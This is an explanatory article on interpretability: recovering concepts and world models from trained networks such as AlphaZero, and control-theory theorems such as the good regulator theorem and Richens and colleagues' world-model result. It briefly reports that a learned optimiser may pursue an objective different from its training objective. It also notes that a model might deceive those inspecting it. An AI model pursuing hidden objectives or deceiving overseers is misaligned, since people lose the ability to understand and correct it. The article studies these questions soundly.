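# Extracting human-comprehensible concepts from the learned models of high-performing optimisers

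## What a learned model is, and what extracting a concept from it means

Concept extraction is a branch of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. It starts from a system that does something well, sometimes better than any person, although nobody wrote down how. The standard example is a self-taught chess program. Researchers try to recover the knowledge behind the performance and put it in a form that people can check and, ideally, learn.

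The benefits sought from extracting concepts differ by field. A program that diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors is useful, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that passing on the reasons behind its diagnoses could also advance medicine. In other fields the concern is reliability. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that disputes over what networks "really" learn are often about whether they will still perform well on cases outside those tested.

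All of this presupposes a model inside the system to find, and "model" is a slippery word. So is "optimiser".

### The training process and what it produces

Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of the numbers inside a network for ones that make the network score well on some measure. The resulting network may or may not be an optimiser as well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well by an objective the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching. Likewise, an image classifier is usually a product of optimisation but doesn't optimise anything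 itself.

When training produces an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and its objective may differ from the training objective. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to either the doors or the red objects. Both habits would have earned the same reward in training, so we can't infer what the trained agent pursues from the training objective alone.

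This definition is strict. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define", named rival accounts by Daniel Dennett and Alex Flint, and described his own as very mechanistic. The 2019 paper also acknowledges that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to push coherently towards a goal. A looser term is therefore useful. A *learned optimiser* is a trained system that itself steers outcomes towards a goal, regardless of how it works internally. Whether it searches internally is then an empirical question, and often the one researchers want to answer.

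### Weights, activations and policy in a very small network

A network that runs a heater might receive two numbers, the room temperature and the target temperature, and have two internal units. The first unit subtracts the room temperature from the target, the second subtracts the target from the room temperature, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The heater runs if the first unit holds the larger number and stays off otherwise. With the room at 17 degrees and the target at 20, the units hold 3 and 0, so the heater runs. With the room at 22 and the target still at 20, they hold 0 and 2, so it stays off.

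The *weights* are the multipliers that the units apply to their inputs, here +1 and −1. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The 3 and the 0 are *activations*, which change from one input to the next. The *policy* is the system's overall rule for choosing an action, given what it observes and any goal it receives. Here the rule is to heat when the room is colder than the target. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, write a policy as a map π from the history so far, h, and a goal, ψ, to an action, a. In other definitions, the policy outputs a probability for each action.

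Doubling all four weights changes the activations for the cold room to 6 and 0, but the heater behaves exactly as before. Different weights and activations can therefore produce the same policy, so a complete description of a system's behaviour does not determine how the system produces it.

### Three claims behind "it contains a model"

The phrase "world model" is widely used without an agreed meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to simulators, video generators and predictors of physical dynamics, and notes that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. Saying that a learned optimiser has a world model can mean three different things.

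One is about behaviour. The *transition function* of an environment, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action taken a. Richens and colleagues call any approximation to this function with bounded error a world model. They prove that if an agent does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals that take several steps, its policy alone determines such an approximation. Somebody who could consult the policy on enough goals could therefore calculate approximately how the environment works, whatever the agent's architecture or training. An older theorem by Conant and Ashby also concerns when controlling a system requires a model of it.

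Another claim is about encoding. Li and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, *w*. A camera turns the room into an image, α(*w*), and the first part of the network turns the image into activations, *f*₁(α(*w*)). Now suppose some simple function *g* converts those activations into the robot's place on a floor plan. If φ(*w*) is its actual place on the plan, the network contains a world model when

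φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))),

at least approximately, since real networks are rarely exact. Nothing in this requires the network to represent what would happen if the robot moved. The state of the room is enough.

The definition requires *g* to be simple because an unrestricted function could do the computation itself, and success would then be evidence mainly that the camera image held the information. Li and colleagues therefore restrict *g*, typically to linear functions, and add a further test. The network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function can read the same thing straight from the input. The heater network fails this test because the gap between room and target, which its units encode, can be found by subtracting one input from the other. Word statistics are a less artificial example. Counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear model of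 relations such as country and capital, so finding those relations inside a network fed with such counts may reveal little about the network.

The last claim is that the system plans, using what it encodes to work out where different actions would lead and choosing accordingly. This is what most people picture when they hear "world model", and it is the hardest of the three claims to make precise. Li and colleagues would like a testable criterion for whether a network simulates outcomes internally, but leave it to future work.

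An ordinary thermostat shows that these claims are distinct. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, so in a thin sense it encodes one fact about the room, though the sensor supplies that fact directly. It doesn't plan. Its switching rule is the same in a draughty barn as in a well-sealed flat, so nobody could work out from the rule how fast either warms up. Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that look only one step ahead. Even if a policy is optimal for every goal due at the next step, no informative bound on the transition probabilities can be derived from it.

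The next example is a robot that gets from its dock to the kitchen by following a memorised list of turns. It has no map and doesn't track its position, and it will drive into a chair left in the corridor. An observer could learn almost nothing about the building from its behaviour beyond one path. Now suppose the list is replaced by an enormous table that gives the best action for every position, history and goal, including either-or goals. The theorem applies to any sufficiently competent policy, so on the behavioural claim this table contains a world model. Li and colleagues do not count such a table as a world model. They point out that a look-up table could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from the moves so far, and that it would be unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game.

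The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Such a table also probably could not exist for anything much larger than tic-tac-toe. A trained network with the same competence would have to use far fewer numbers, and whether it does so by encoding the state of the world has to be tested experimentally.

A route planner keeps a map, tracks its own position, tries out routes on the map and drives the shortest. If the map is right and the planner can handle enough destinations, all three claims hold. If the map shows a door that has since been bricked up, the planner still plans, but its policy reflects a building that no longer exists. A different robot could track its position accurately but steer by bumping into things and turning, without using the position it encodes. When the corridor is clear, the planner and the robot with the list take the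 same path to the kitchen. To distinguish them, someone has to block the corridor or examine how the machines work inside.

### AlphaZero

Much of the work on extracting concepts uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a number, *v*, that estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search explores many continuations from the current position, favouring moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high probability under **p**, and that have led to positions with a high *v*. AlphaZero then picks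 its move according to how often the search visited each one.

Training ties the parts together. After each game of self-play, gradient descent (a procedure that changes the weights in small steps, each reducing the error) moves *v* towards the actual result *z*, and **p** towards the distribution of visits that the search produced, **π**. The quantity that it reduces is

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²,

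where θ stands for the weights and the last term discourages large ones. So the network gradually takes over conclusions that at first only the search could reach. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games. With so much less searching, the network's judgement must be doing a good deal of the work, and this is why people look for concepts there.

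AlphaZero as a whole is plainly an optimiser even on the strict definition, but only because programmers wrote the search and supplied the rules (the transition function). Training produced only the network, and whether the network on its own does anything like searching is a separate question. Studies differ in which part they examine. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) analyses the network alone and takes its preferred moves directly from **p**, which may differ from the moves AlphaZero would play after searching. Schut and colleagues use the search as well as the network.

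### Concepts, and the assumption that they are directions

McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as a function that a person writes down in advance and that assigns a number to each position. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and a score for how freely the pieces can move gives a range of values. This definition is precise, but it limits the search to ideas that somebody has already had. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 preprint, needs a definition that works without a list of known concepts. It defines a *concept* as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means that it helps with some task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. To check both, Schut and colleagues test whether the concept can be passed to another agent and help it. For example,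 someone who has grasped what a beak is can then pick out beaks on birds.

Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's *activation space*, which has one coordinate for each unit of a layer. In the heater network's two-dimensional activation space, one such direction is (1, −1). Multiplying it coordinate by coordinate with the activations and adding the products gives 3 for the cold room, (3, 0), and −2 for the warm room, (0, 2). In every case, the sum is how far the room is below its target. A direction used in this way is called a *concept vector*. The later layers of AlphaZero's main trunk have 16,384 activations each, but the calculation is the same, and a larger sum is supposed to mean that the position contains more of the concept.

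Sometimes the direction lies along a single unit. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked how favourable the review was. More often the direction runs across many units, and researchers find it by fitting a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict a labelled property from the activations.

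Schut and colleagues admit that linearity is a strong assumption. They make it because linear probes have recovered a wide range of complex concepts from networks in several domains, and they accept that they may miss whatever a network encodes in some other way. For example, a robot's heading runs in a circle, with 359 degrees next to 1, and no single direction can put the points of a circle in that order. Their method treats minimality as a preference for vectors with few non-zero entries, but such a vector is not obviously the same thing as a concise idea. Finding a direction also does not show that the network relies on it. A concept can be present in the activations without affecting the move, so researchers also make *interventions*, deliberate changes to the activations, to see whether the output shifts as predicted.

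### What people know, what the machine knows, and what counts as understanding

Schut and colleagues represent human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets, H and M. They complain that most interpretability research stays in the overlap because it searches networks for concepts that people already have. They are interested in the part of M outside H, *machine-unique knowledge*. Their example is move 37 from the second game of the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero. The move astonished Lee and the commentators.

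A machine can outplay people by calculation alone, but Schut and colleagues exclude that case and count only new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge. The concept behind Move 37 would be whatever allows somebody to find the next move of that kind, rather than the move itself. H is vague, since it could mean what one strong player knows or everything in the written record. Chess suits the research partly because its long history lets researchers estimate H fairly well.

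The definition of machine-unique knowledge doesn't guarantee that people could acquire it. A concept is *human-comprehensible* only if a person can use it on cases she has not seen before, either to predict what the system will do or to solve a new problem. Accepting an explanation of the concept is not enough. Schut and colleagues applied this standard first to a second neural network and then to four chess grandmasters, who studied examples of a concept and then worked on new positions.

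Whether a concept is comprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it. A grandmaster may be able to grasp an idea that is far beyond a club player. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea that people learn best when guided through something slightly too hard to manage alone. They also distinguish inspecting a model, by measuring its internals, from being taught by it in conversation. Teaching may be better for conveying unfamiliar ideas, but it depends on the model's cooperation, and they recommend inspection where the stakes are high and a model might deceive.

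An extracted concept does not need a name either. Schut and colleagues find their chess concepts hard to label without oversimplifying, and describe one roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". That phrase is too vague to lead a player to a move, so they give the learner a set of positions, each with the line of play that AlphaZero preferred.

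## When controlling a system well requires a model of it

Several theorems address whether anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If they applied to trained networks, researchers would know before looking inside a network that it contained a model. The best known is the good regulator theorem, from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals. It proves much less than its name suggests, and later authors have tried either to repair it or to prove a different theorem with a similar aim.

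### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that building a model is necessary to design a controller. Most engineers at the time regarded it as one way among many. The paper's setting has three variables. S is the state of the system under control, such as the positions and remaining fuel of the aircraft around an airport. R is the action of the regulator, here the control tower. Z is the outcome, given by Z = ψ(R, S) for some fixed function ψ. The states occur with fixed probabilities p(S), and a regulator is a rule p(R | S) that gives the probability of each action in each state.

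A regulator succeeds, by their definition, if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and H(Z) is 0 if the same outcome always occurs and 1 if there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby chose entropy over the average size of the error because it also works for outcomes that have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

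The proof rests on the lemma that, in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in state s the regulator sometimes takes r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome, z₂. One of those outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always took the action leading to that outcome when in s, the probabilities of the outcomes would become more unequal and entropy would fall, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Any randomness in an optimal regulator is therefore a choice between actions with the same result. Removing it doesn't change the outcome and leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state. This proves the theorem that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of S.

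As a small example, suppose a regulator controls the temperature in a greenhouse. Each morning is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and the regulator can heat, wait or open the vents. The temperature inside depends on the weather and the action as follows.

| Morning | Heat | Wait | Vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | right | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | right | right |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | right |

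Suppose a regulator heats on three cold mornings out of four and waits on the fourth. On mild mornings it tosses a coin to choose between waiting and venting, and on hot ones it vents. The temperature is then right with probability 11/12 and too cold with probability 1/12, so its entropy is about 0.41 bits. Heating on every cold morning reduces the entropy to zero. The coin toss is unnecessary because waiting and venting both give the right temperature on mild mornings, so the simplest regulator always waits (or always vents). If it always waits, it maps cold weather to heating, mild weather to waiting and hot weather to venting.

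Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the weather because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". They acknowledge that much depends on this definition, since "isomorphism" has so many meanings that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions. They also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, but say that all of these are unnecessarily complicated.

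### Why the theorem says little about models

If the greenhouse instead has a boiler so powerful that heating makes it too hot even on a cold morning, no action gives the right temperature on cold mornings. The only outcome the regulator can produce every day is then "too hot", and it can do this by heating every day. The outcome then has zero entropy, and the regulator has no needless randomness. By the theorem, this regulator is a model of the weather even though it ignores the weather and overheats the plants, because a constant is a function of S.

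John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, points out in the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that merely copies its input to its output would also count as a model, however complicated the system. The proof assumes that the regulator receives the true state S directly, whereas real controllers have to infer the state from sensors. Li and colleagues credit the 1970 paper with inspiring much later work, including their own definition, but they don't think the theorem is immediately useful for neural networks, because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice.

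The boiler also shows why entropy is an odd standard of success. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader objected that a regulator that can't reliably keep the streets clean could minimise entropy by leaving them full of rubbish. Another replied that "good" in the paper means good at keeping the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed that a regular outcome was desirable. Wentworth answered that Z can be almost anything. If Z contains more random coin flips when the result is worse, then low entropy goes with high utility (a number for how desirable the result is). He accepted that the original proof doesn't work for an outcome built this way.

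### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth's post changes the theorem in stages. First, the regulator receives some data X instead of S itself. If X is enough to work out S exactly, the old proof still holds, and the regulator's action is a function of S even though it never receives S. But this only means that the regulator *behaves* as if it reconstructs the state and then acts on it. Its inner workings could be quite different.

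Next, he drops entropy in favour of expected utility and lets X be incomplete. For data x, the best action r is the one that maximises

Σ P(s | x) u(r, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states and u is the utility of taking r in state s. The probabilities P(s | x) are the *posterior distribution*, meaning how likely each state is once the data are in. The data enter this formula only through the posterior. So if two sets of data give the same posterior, they pose the same problem, and a regulator with no needless variation will act identically on both. That is still a claim about behaviour.

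The last stage gives the regulator a memory. The regulator first receives data, X, and stores a summary, M, before the data disappear. Later, a second piece of information, Y, arrives and determines which decision problem the regulator faces. The regulator must choose its action using only M and Y. Since it doesn't know Y in advance, it has to keep whatever might turn out to matter. Wentworth also requires M to contain as little information as possible.

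From this it follows that M is equivalent to the posterior, and the argument has two halves. Suppose that two sets of data, x and x′, lead to the same posterior. Then the best action is the same for both, whatever Y turns out to be, and storing any difference between them would waste memory. So M(x) = M(x′). Now suppose the posteriors differ. Wentworth assumes that the possible values of Y are varied enough for at least one of them to call for different actions after x and after x′. If the memory were the same in both cases, the regulator would do the same thing when that Y arrived, and in one case it would be wrong. So M(x) ≠ M(x′). Memory states and posteriors therefore match one to one. (The proof assumes for simplicity that there is a single optimal strategy.)

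The result depends on four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to carry the first part forward until it decides.
3. Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps the minimum that optimal decisions allow.
4. The later information can select many different problems, enough that any two different posteriors call for different actions in at least one of them.

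A person watches ten flips of a coin of unknown bias and will later be offered a ticket that pays £1 if the next flip is heads. She will learn the price only after the ten flips. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. If every bias was equally likely at the start, then after *k* heads the probability density of a bias θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ. This formula doesn't depend on the order of the flips, so all 210 sequences with six heads, for example, give the same posterior. An efficient memory therefore merges sequences with the same number of heads. That leaves 11 possible memories, one for each count from 0 to 10, which can be stored in four binary digits instead of ten.

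She needs all 11 memories if she doesn't know the price in advance. The chance of heads on the next flip is (*k* + 1)/12, which is about 58% after six heads and 67% after seven, so at a price of 60p she should refuse the ticket after six heads and buy it after seven. For any two counts, there is a price at which she should buy after one and refuse after the other, so she can't merge them without sometimes making the wrong decision. If she had known all along that the price would be 60p, she would only have needed to remember whether there were at least seven heads. Two memories would have been enough, and nobody could have recovered the posterior from them.

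This is a model of the *state* of the system, here the bias of the coin. It contains nothing about how actions change the world, unless that is one of the unknowns that S covers. The theorem also does not specify the encoding. The 11 memories could be the numbers 0 to 10 or 11 arbitrary symbols, and a simple probe might read the numbers but not the symbols.

Another blog post, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, argues that all this is a corollary of a familiar idea in statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic. This is the smallest summary of some data that keeps everything relevant to an unknown quantity, and the count of heads is the textbook example. The post adds that an agent needs to model only the utility of what it does, which is why model-free reinforcement learning (learning which actions work well without learning the transition function) is possible. Wentworth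 commented that he fully agreed about the original theorem and at least partly about his own version. How far the point about utility counts against his version depends on the fourth condition. If the price is fixed, utility comes down to a single yes or no, but if every price is possible, a list of the right answers would reveal the count of heads, so modelling the utility amounts to modelling the coin.

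### Counting the bits a controller must have

Wentworth's result applies only to a perfect regulator. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) gives a lower bound on how much information about the system any controller must be using. This bound is more general, but it relies on a much weaker idea of a model.

They compare two kinds of control. An *open-loop* controller acts without regard to the state of the system. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a hand brake as an example. A *closed-loop* controller has some information about the state and lets its action depend on it. Let S be the state before the controller acts, S′ the state afterwards, and C the action. The controller reduces entropy by ΔH = H(S) − H(S′). The bound is

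ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(S; C).

Here ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve from any starting distribution. The last term is the *mutual information* between state and action, H(S) − H(S | C), which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. So each bit of information the controller gathers about the state allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

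The blog post *Proof Explained* goes through the derivation. Consider only the occasions on which a closed-loop controller takes some particular action c. On those occasions it does exactly what an open-loop controller that always takes c would do, except that the starting states follow the narrower distribution P(S | c). So the reduction on those occasions, H(S | c) − H(S′ | c), can't exceed ΔH_open. Averaging over the actions gives

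H(S | C) − H(S′ | C) ≤ ΔH_open.

Adding I(S; C) to both sides turns the first term into H(S). The bound follows because H(S′) is never smaller than H(S′ | C). The open-loop term has to cover every starting distribution because P(S | c) might be any of them.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a system that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. The two states start equally likely, so the system has one bit of entropy. A controller that can't observe the state can't reduce this entropy, because the two states remain equally likely whether or not it flips them, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that can observe the state flips every 1 and leaves every 0. The system always ends at 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the controller could also reset the system to 0 from either state, it could remove that bit without observing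 the state.

An observer can also use the bound to infer from the results alone that a controller must be getting information, though the bound may seriously underestimate how much. In an example in *Proof Explained*, a random string of five binary digits becomes 00000 if the controller guesses it and otherwise stays the same. An open-loop controller, which doesn't see the string, can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit. A controller that sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the fifth reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. So it must have at least 1.17 bits of information, and it actually has 4. Testing the same controller only on strings that end in 1 raises the lower bound to 3 bits.

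Mutual information between a controller's actions and the system's present state shows only that the two are correlated, which is also true of a light switch wired to a sensor. This is much weaker than having a world model. A controller also has to choose actions that suit the system's dynamics, and *Proof Explained* lists a theorem about that as future work.

### The internal model principle

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) informally states a control engineering theorem about dynamics, which is that a good controller contains a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track.

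His familiar example is the integrator in a PID controller (proportional–integral–derivative, the standard industrial type). Suppose a car's cruise control opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below the set speed. Holding 100 km/h against the wind takes some throttle, but at exactly 100 the error is zero and so is the throttle, so the car settles a little below the target. An integrator solves this by keeping a running total of past errors. Once the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and holds the throttle where it is. A constant target speed follows the rule "the next value equals the present one", and so does the running total when the error is zero. In this very limited sense, the controller contains a copy of whatever generates the target.

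Wonham proves a general version for systems with finitely many states. If the whole system is stable, tracking is perfect, the controller responds only to errors, and the outside signal is detectable through the controller's state, then the controller's dynamics during tracking are a faithful copy of the dynamics outside. He also argues that perfect tracking can survive small changes in the system's parameters only with both error feedback and an internal model. These premises are strong, and perfect tracking is the most demanding. The copy covers only the process that generates the signal, and Wonham leaves learning and adaptation open.

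### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that do their jobs with no apparent model. These machines look like counterexamples to the idea that controlling a system well requires a model of it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accommodates them by changing what it means to have a model.

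Their agent and its environment each have a state, and together they move from one pair of states to the next by fixed rules with no randomness. An observer decides which pairs count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set K of good pairs that the two never leave once they are in it. Nothing here has to be optimal or minimal. Virgo and colleagues then define, for each state x of the agent,

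B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K},

the set of environment states that can accompany x. They propose to read B(x) as the agent's belief about where the environment is. They prove that these beliefs update sensibly. If you started out knowing only that the environment was somewhere in B(x), and then learned the agent's action and what its sensor detected, every state you still thought possible would be in the agent's next belief. The agent may forget things, but it never rules out something that its evidence leaves open.

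Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The heater switches off at 21 degrees, switches on at 19, and stays in its current state at 20. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, it warms to 21, cools back to 19, and never leaves that range. The set K has four pairs: on with 19 or 20, and off with 20 or 21. An observer can say that the heater "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 when it is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs are always true and always update correctly, but they only restate how the heater and the room change together.

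Virgo and colleagues argue that such a model depends on the observer as well as the machine, since another observer could choose a different K and attribute different beliefs. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so one unchanging belief, but they see little reason to take that belief seriously. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has a far less trivial model, because her beliefs change with each clue. They don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is, though they think the question deserves more work.

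This is quite different from finding a model inside a network. To write down B, the observer must already know how the environment works and which pairs are in K, but somebody who extracts a model hopes to learn such things from the network. B also doesn't have to be simple, whereas the test that Li and colleagues propose requires a simple function from activations to the state of the world. If a trained robot stays upright, the theorem guarantees that somebody could describe it as having beliefs about the floor, but not that a probe would find the slope of the floor in its activations.

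### Trained networks are neither optimal nor minimal

Wentworth's result comes closest of these to giving a reason to expect a model inside a trained network, so it matters how much of the result still holds when a network doesn't fully meet his conditions.

Minimality is the easier condition to give up. Training usually doesn't penalise a network for storing information it will never need, and a large network has plenty of room for it. A network could store all ten coin flips in order, which would give its memory 1,024 states instead of 11. If its decisions were still optimal, any two sequences with different counts would still produce different memories, so the posterior could be recovered in principle. But it might be mixed up with a lot of other information, and recovering it might mean doing the counting oneself.

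Dropping the requirement of optimality weakens the argument more. Suppose the price of the ticket is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1, and a network treats five heads and six heads as the same, buying whenever the price is below the midpoint between their two correct values. It makes mistakes only at prices very close to that midpoint. When the count is five or six, this costs it less than a tenth of a penny per bet on average. Training that rewards only winnings would put very little pressure on the network to correct the confusion. So a network can perform excellently by any ordinary standard even though its memory has lost distinctions that an optimal one would keep.

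A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that something like the theorem should hold anyway. During training, the part of a network that carries information forward would increasingly store whatever had mattered to performance so far, even if the training data never covered every possible problem. Wentworth thought this was basically correct, but said that applying the theorem to a particular network would require deciding carefully which parts count as the system, the memory and the two inputs, and that the choices would differ between architectures. Another reader pointed to newer theorems that allow an agent to be imperfect, within a limit. Richens and colleagues' theorem on general agents is of this kind.

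## Recovering a model of the environment from behaviour alone

Richens and colleagues replace the perfect regulator with an agent that may fail often, and give a procedure for extracting its world model. An experimenter gives the agent a goal, records the first action it chooses, and repeats this with different goals, without needing access to weights or activations. "World model" here again means an approximation to the transition function, rather than an encoding of the present state.

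### What the agent must be able to do

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The transition probabilities stay fixed, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

The simplest goals require a particular state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these into a sequence that the agent must complete in order, or into several sequences from which it can choose. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and alert her. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

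Even the best policy can fail by chance, so Richens and colleagues compare an agent's performance with that of the best possible policy. An agent has *failure rate* δ if, on every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve. If the best policy would get the machine dealt with 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. The agent's policy must also be deterministic.

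### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot in a hall can try to drive over a raised doorsill into the kitchen. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, and otherwise the robot stays in the hall. The experimenter doesn't know this probability, so she asks the robot either to turn left now and then get over the sill *at most* k times in 100 attempts, or to turn right now and then get over it *more than* k times in 100 attempts. The robot has unlimited time to return to the hall after each attempt.

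The robot's first turn commits it to one side of a bet. When k is 29, the probability of at most 29 successes is 46%, so an optimal robot turns right. When k is 30, the probability of at most 30 is 55%, so it turns left. The experimenter raises k from zero, sees the switch at 30, and divides by 100 to get 0.3. The published algorithm subtracts a half from k first, which gives 0.295. The robot doesn't have to make the 100 attempts, because the experimenter needs only its first action. The robot takes that action before it has any chance to practise, so whatever guides the action must already be in the policy.

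An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but it can take the worse side of the bet only if that side's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the better side's. With δ = 0.1 it still has to switch at exactly 30. With δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 28 to 32, and with δ = 0.9 anywhere from 24 to 36. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

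Theorem 1 puts a general limit on the error. Write P for the true probability P(s′ | s, a) and P̂ for the estimate. If the agent has failure rate δ on all goals of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Each attempt at the sill uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the sill and one for the outcome, and the opening turn adds one more, so a goal with 100 attempts has depth 201. At P = 0.3, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.07 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101, which allow 50 attempts. The error is at most about 0.02 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 10,001. The second agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but its choices allow a more precise estimate of the probability.

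The theorem implies that, for any failure rate below 1, the error in the recovered model shrinks towards zero as the depth of the goals grows. An agent with even modest success on all very deep goals must therefore have an accurate model of its environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning how its environment works.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, then at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 the error could be nearly 0.005, almost five times P. A capable agent may therefore have learned nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts. The method recovers the probabilities of certain and impossible transitions exactly, because any agent with δ below 1 must reject an option that cannot succeed.

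### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Theorem 2 shows that no other method could give one for agents that look only one step ahead.

An optimal one-step policy does not determine the probabilities in its environment. Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons, and an agent that wants coffee always presses the left one. The left button might give coffee 90% of the time and the right one 10%, or the figures might be 2% and 1%. The buttons might also be equally good, since always pressing the left one would still be optimal. Richens and colleagues base their proof on this last case. When all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so every one-step policy fits such an environment, whatever the shared probability of coffee.

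The bet about the doorsill can give the value of an unknown probability because it compares that probability with a number the experimenter picked, whereas choosing a button compares two unknown probabilities with each other.

### An experiment in which the agents broke the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random wandering that ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length and a different record for each agent. They then queried the agents using a simplified algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The mean error in the recovered probabilities fell with more training and, up to a point, with deeper goals.

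| Steps of training | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every depth and every length of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee. The recovery still worked, and its mean error fell with depth at about the theorem's rate of 1/√n, with n redefined as the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* failure rate was at most 0.04.

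A small error in an estimated probability can lead to a very bad choice between bets on long runs. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.3 and an agent estimates it at 0.33. Given a choice between betting on 36 successes in a row and betting on 100 failures in a row, the agent will narrowly prefer the successes, which are about 2,000 times less likely. Its failure rate on that goal is almost 1, but an experimenter who infers the probability from its choices is wrong by only 0.03.

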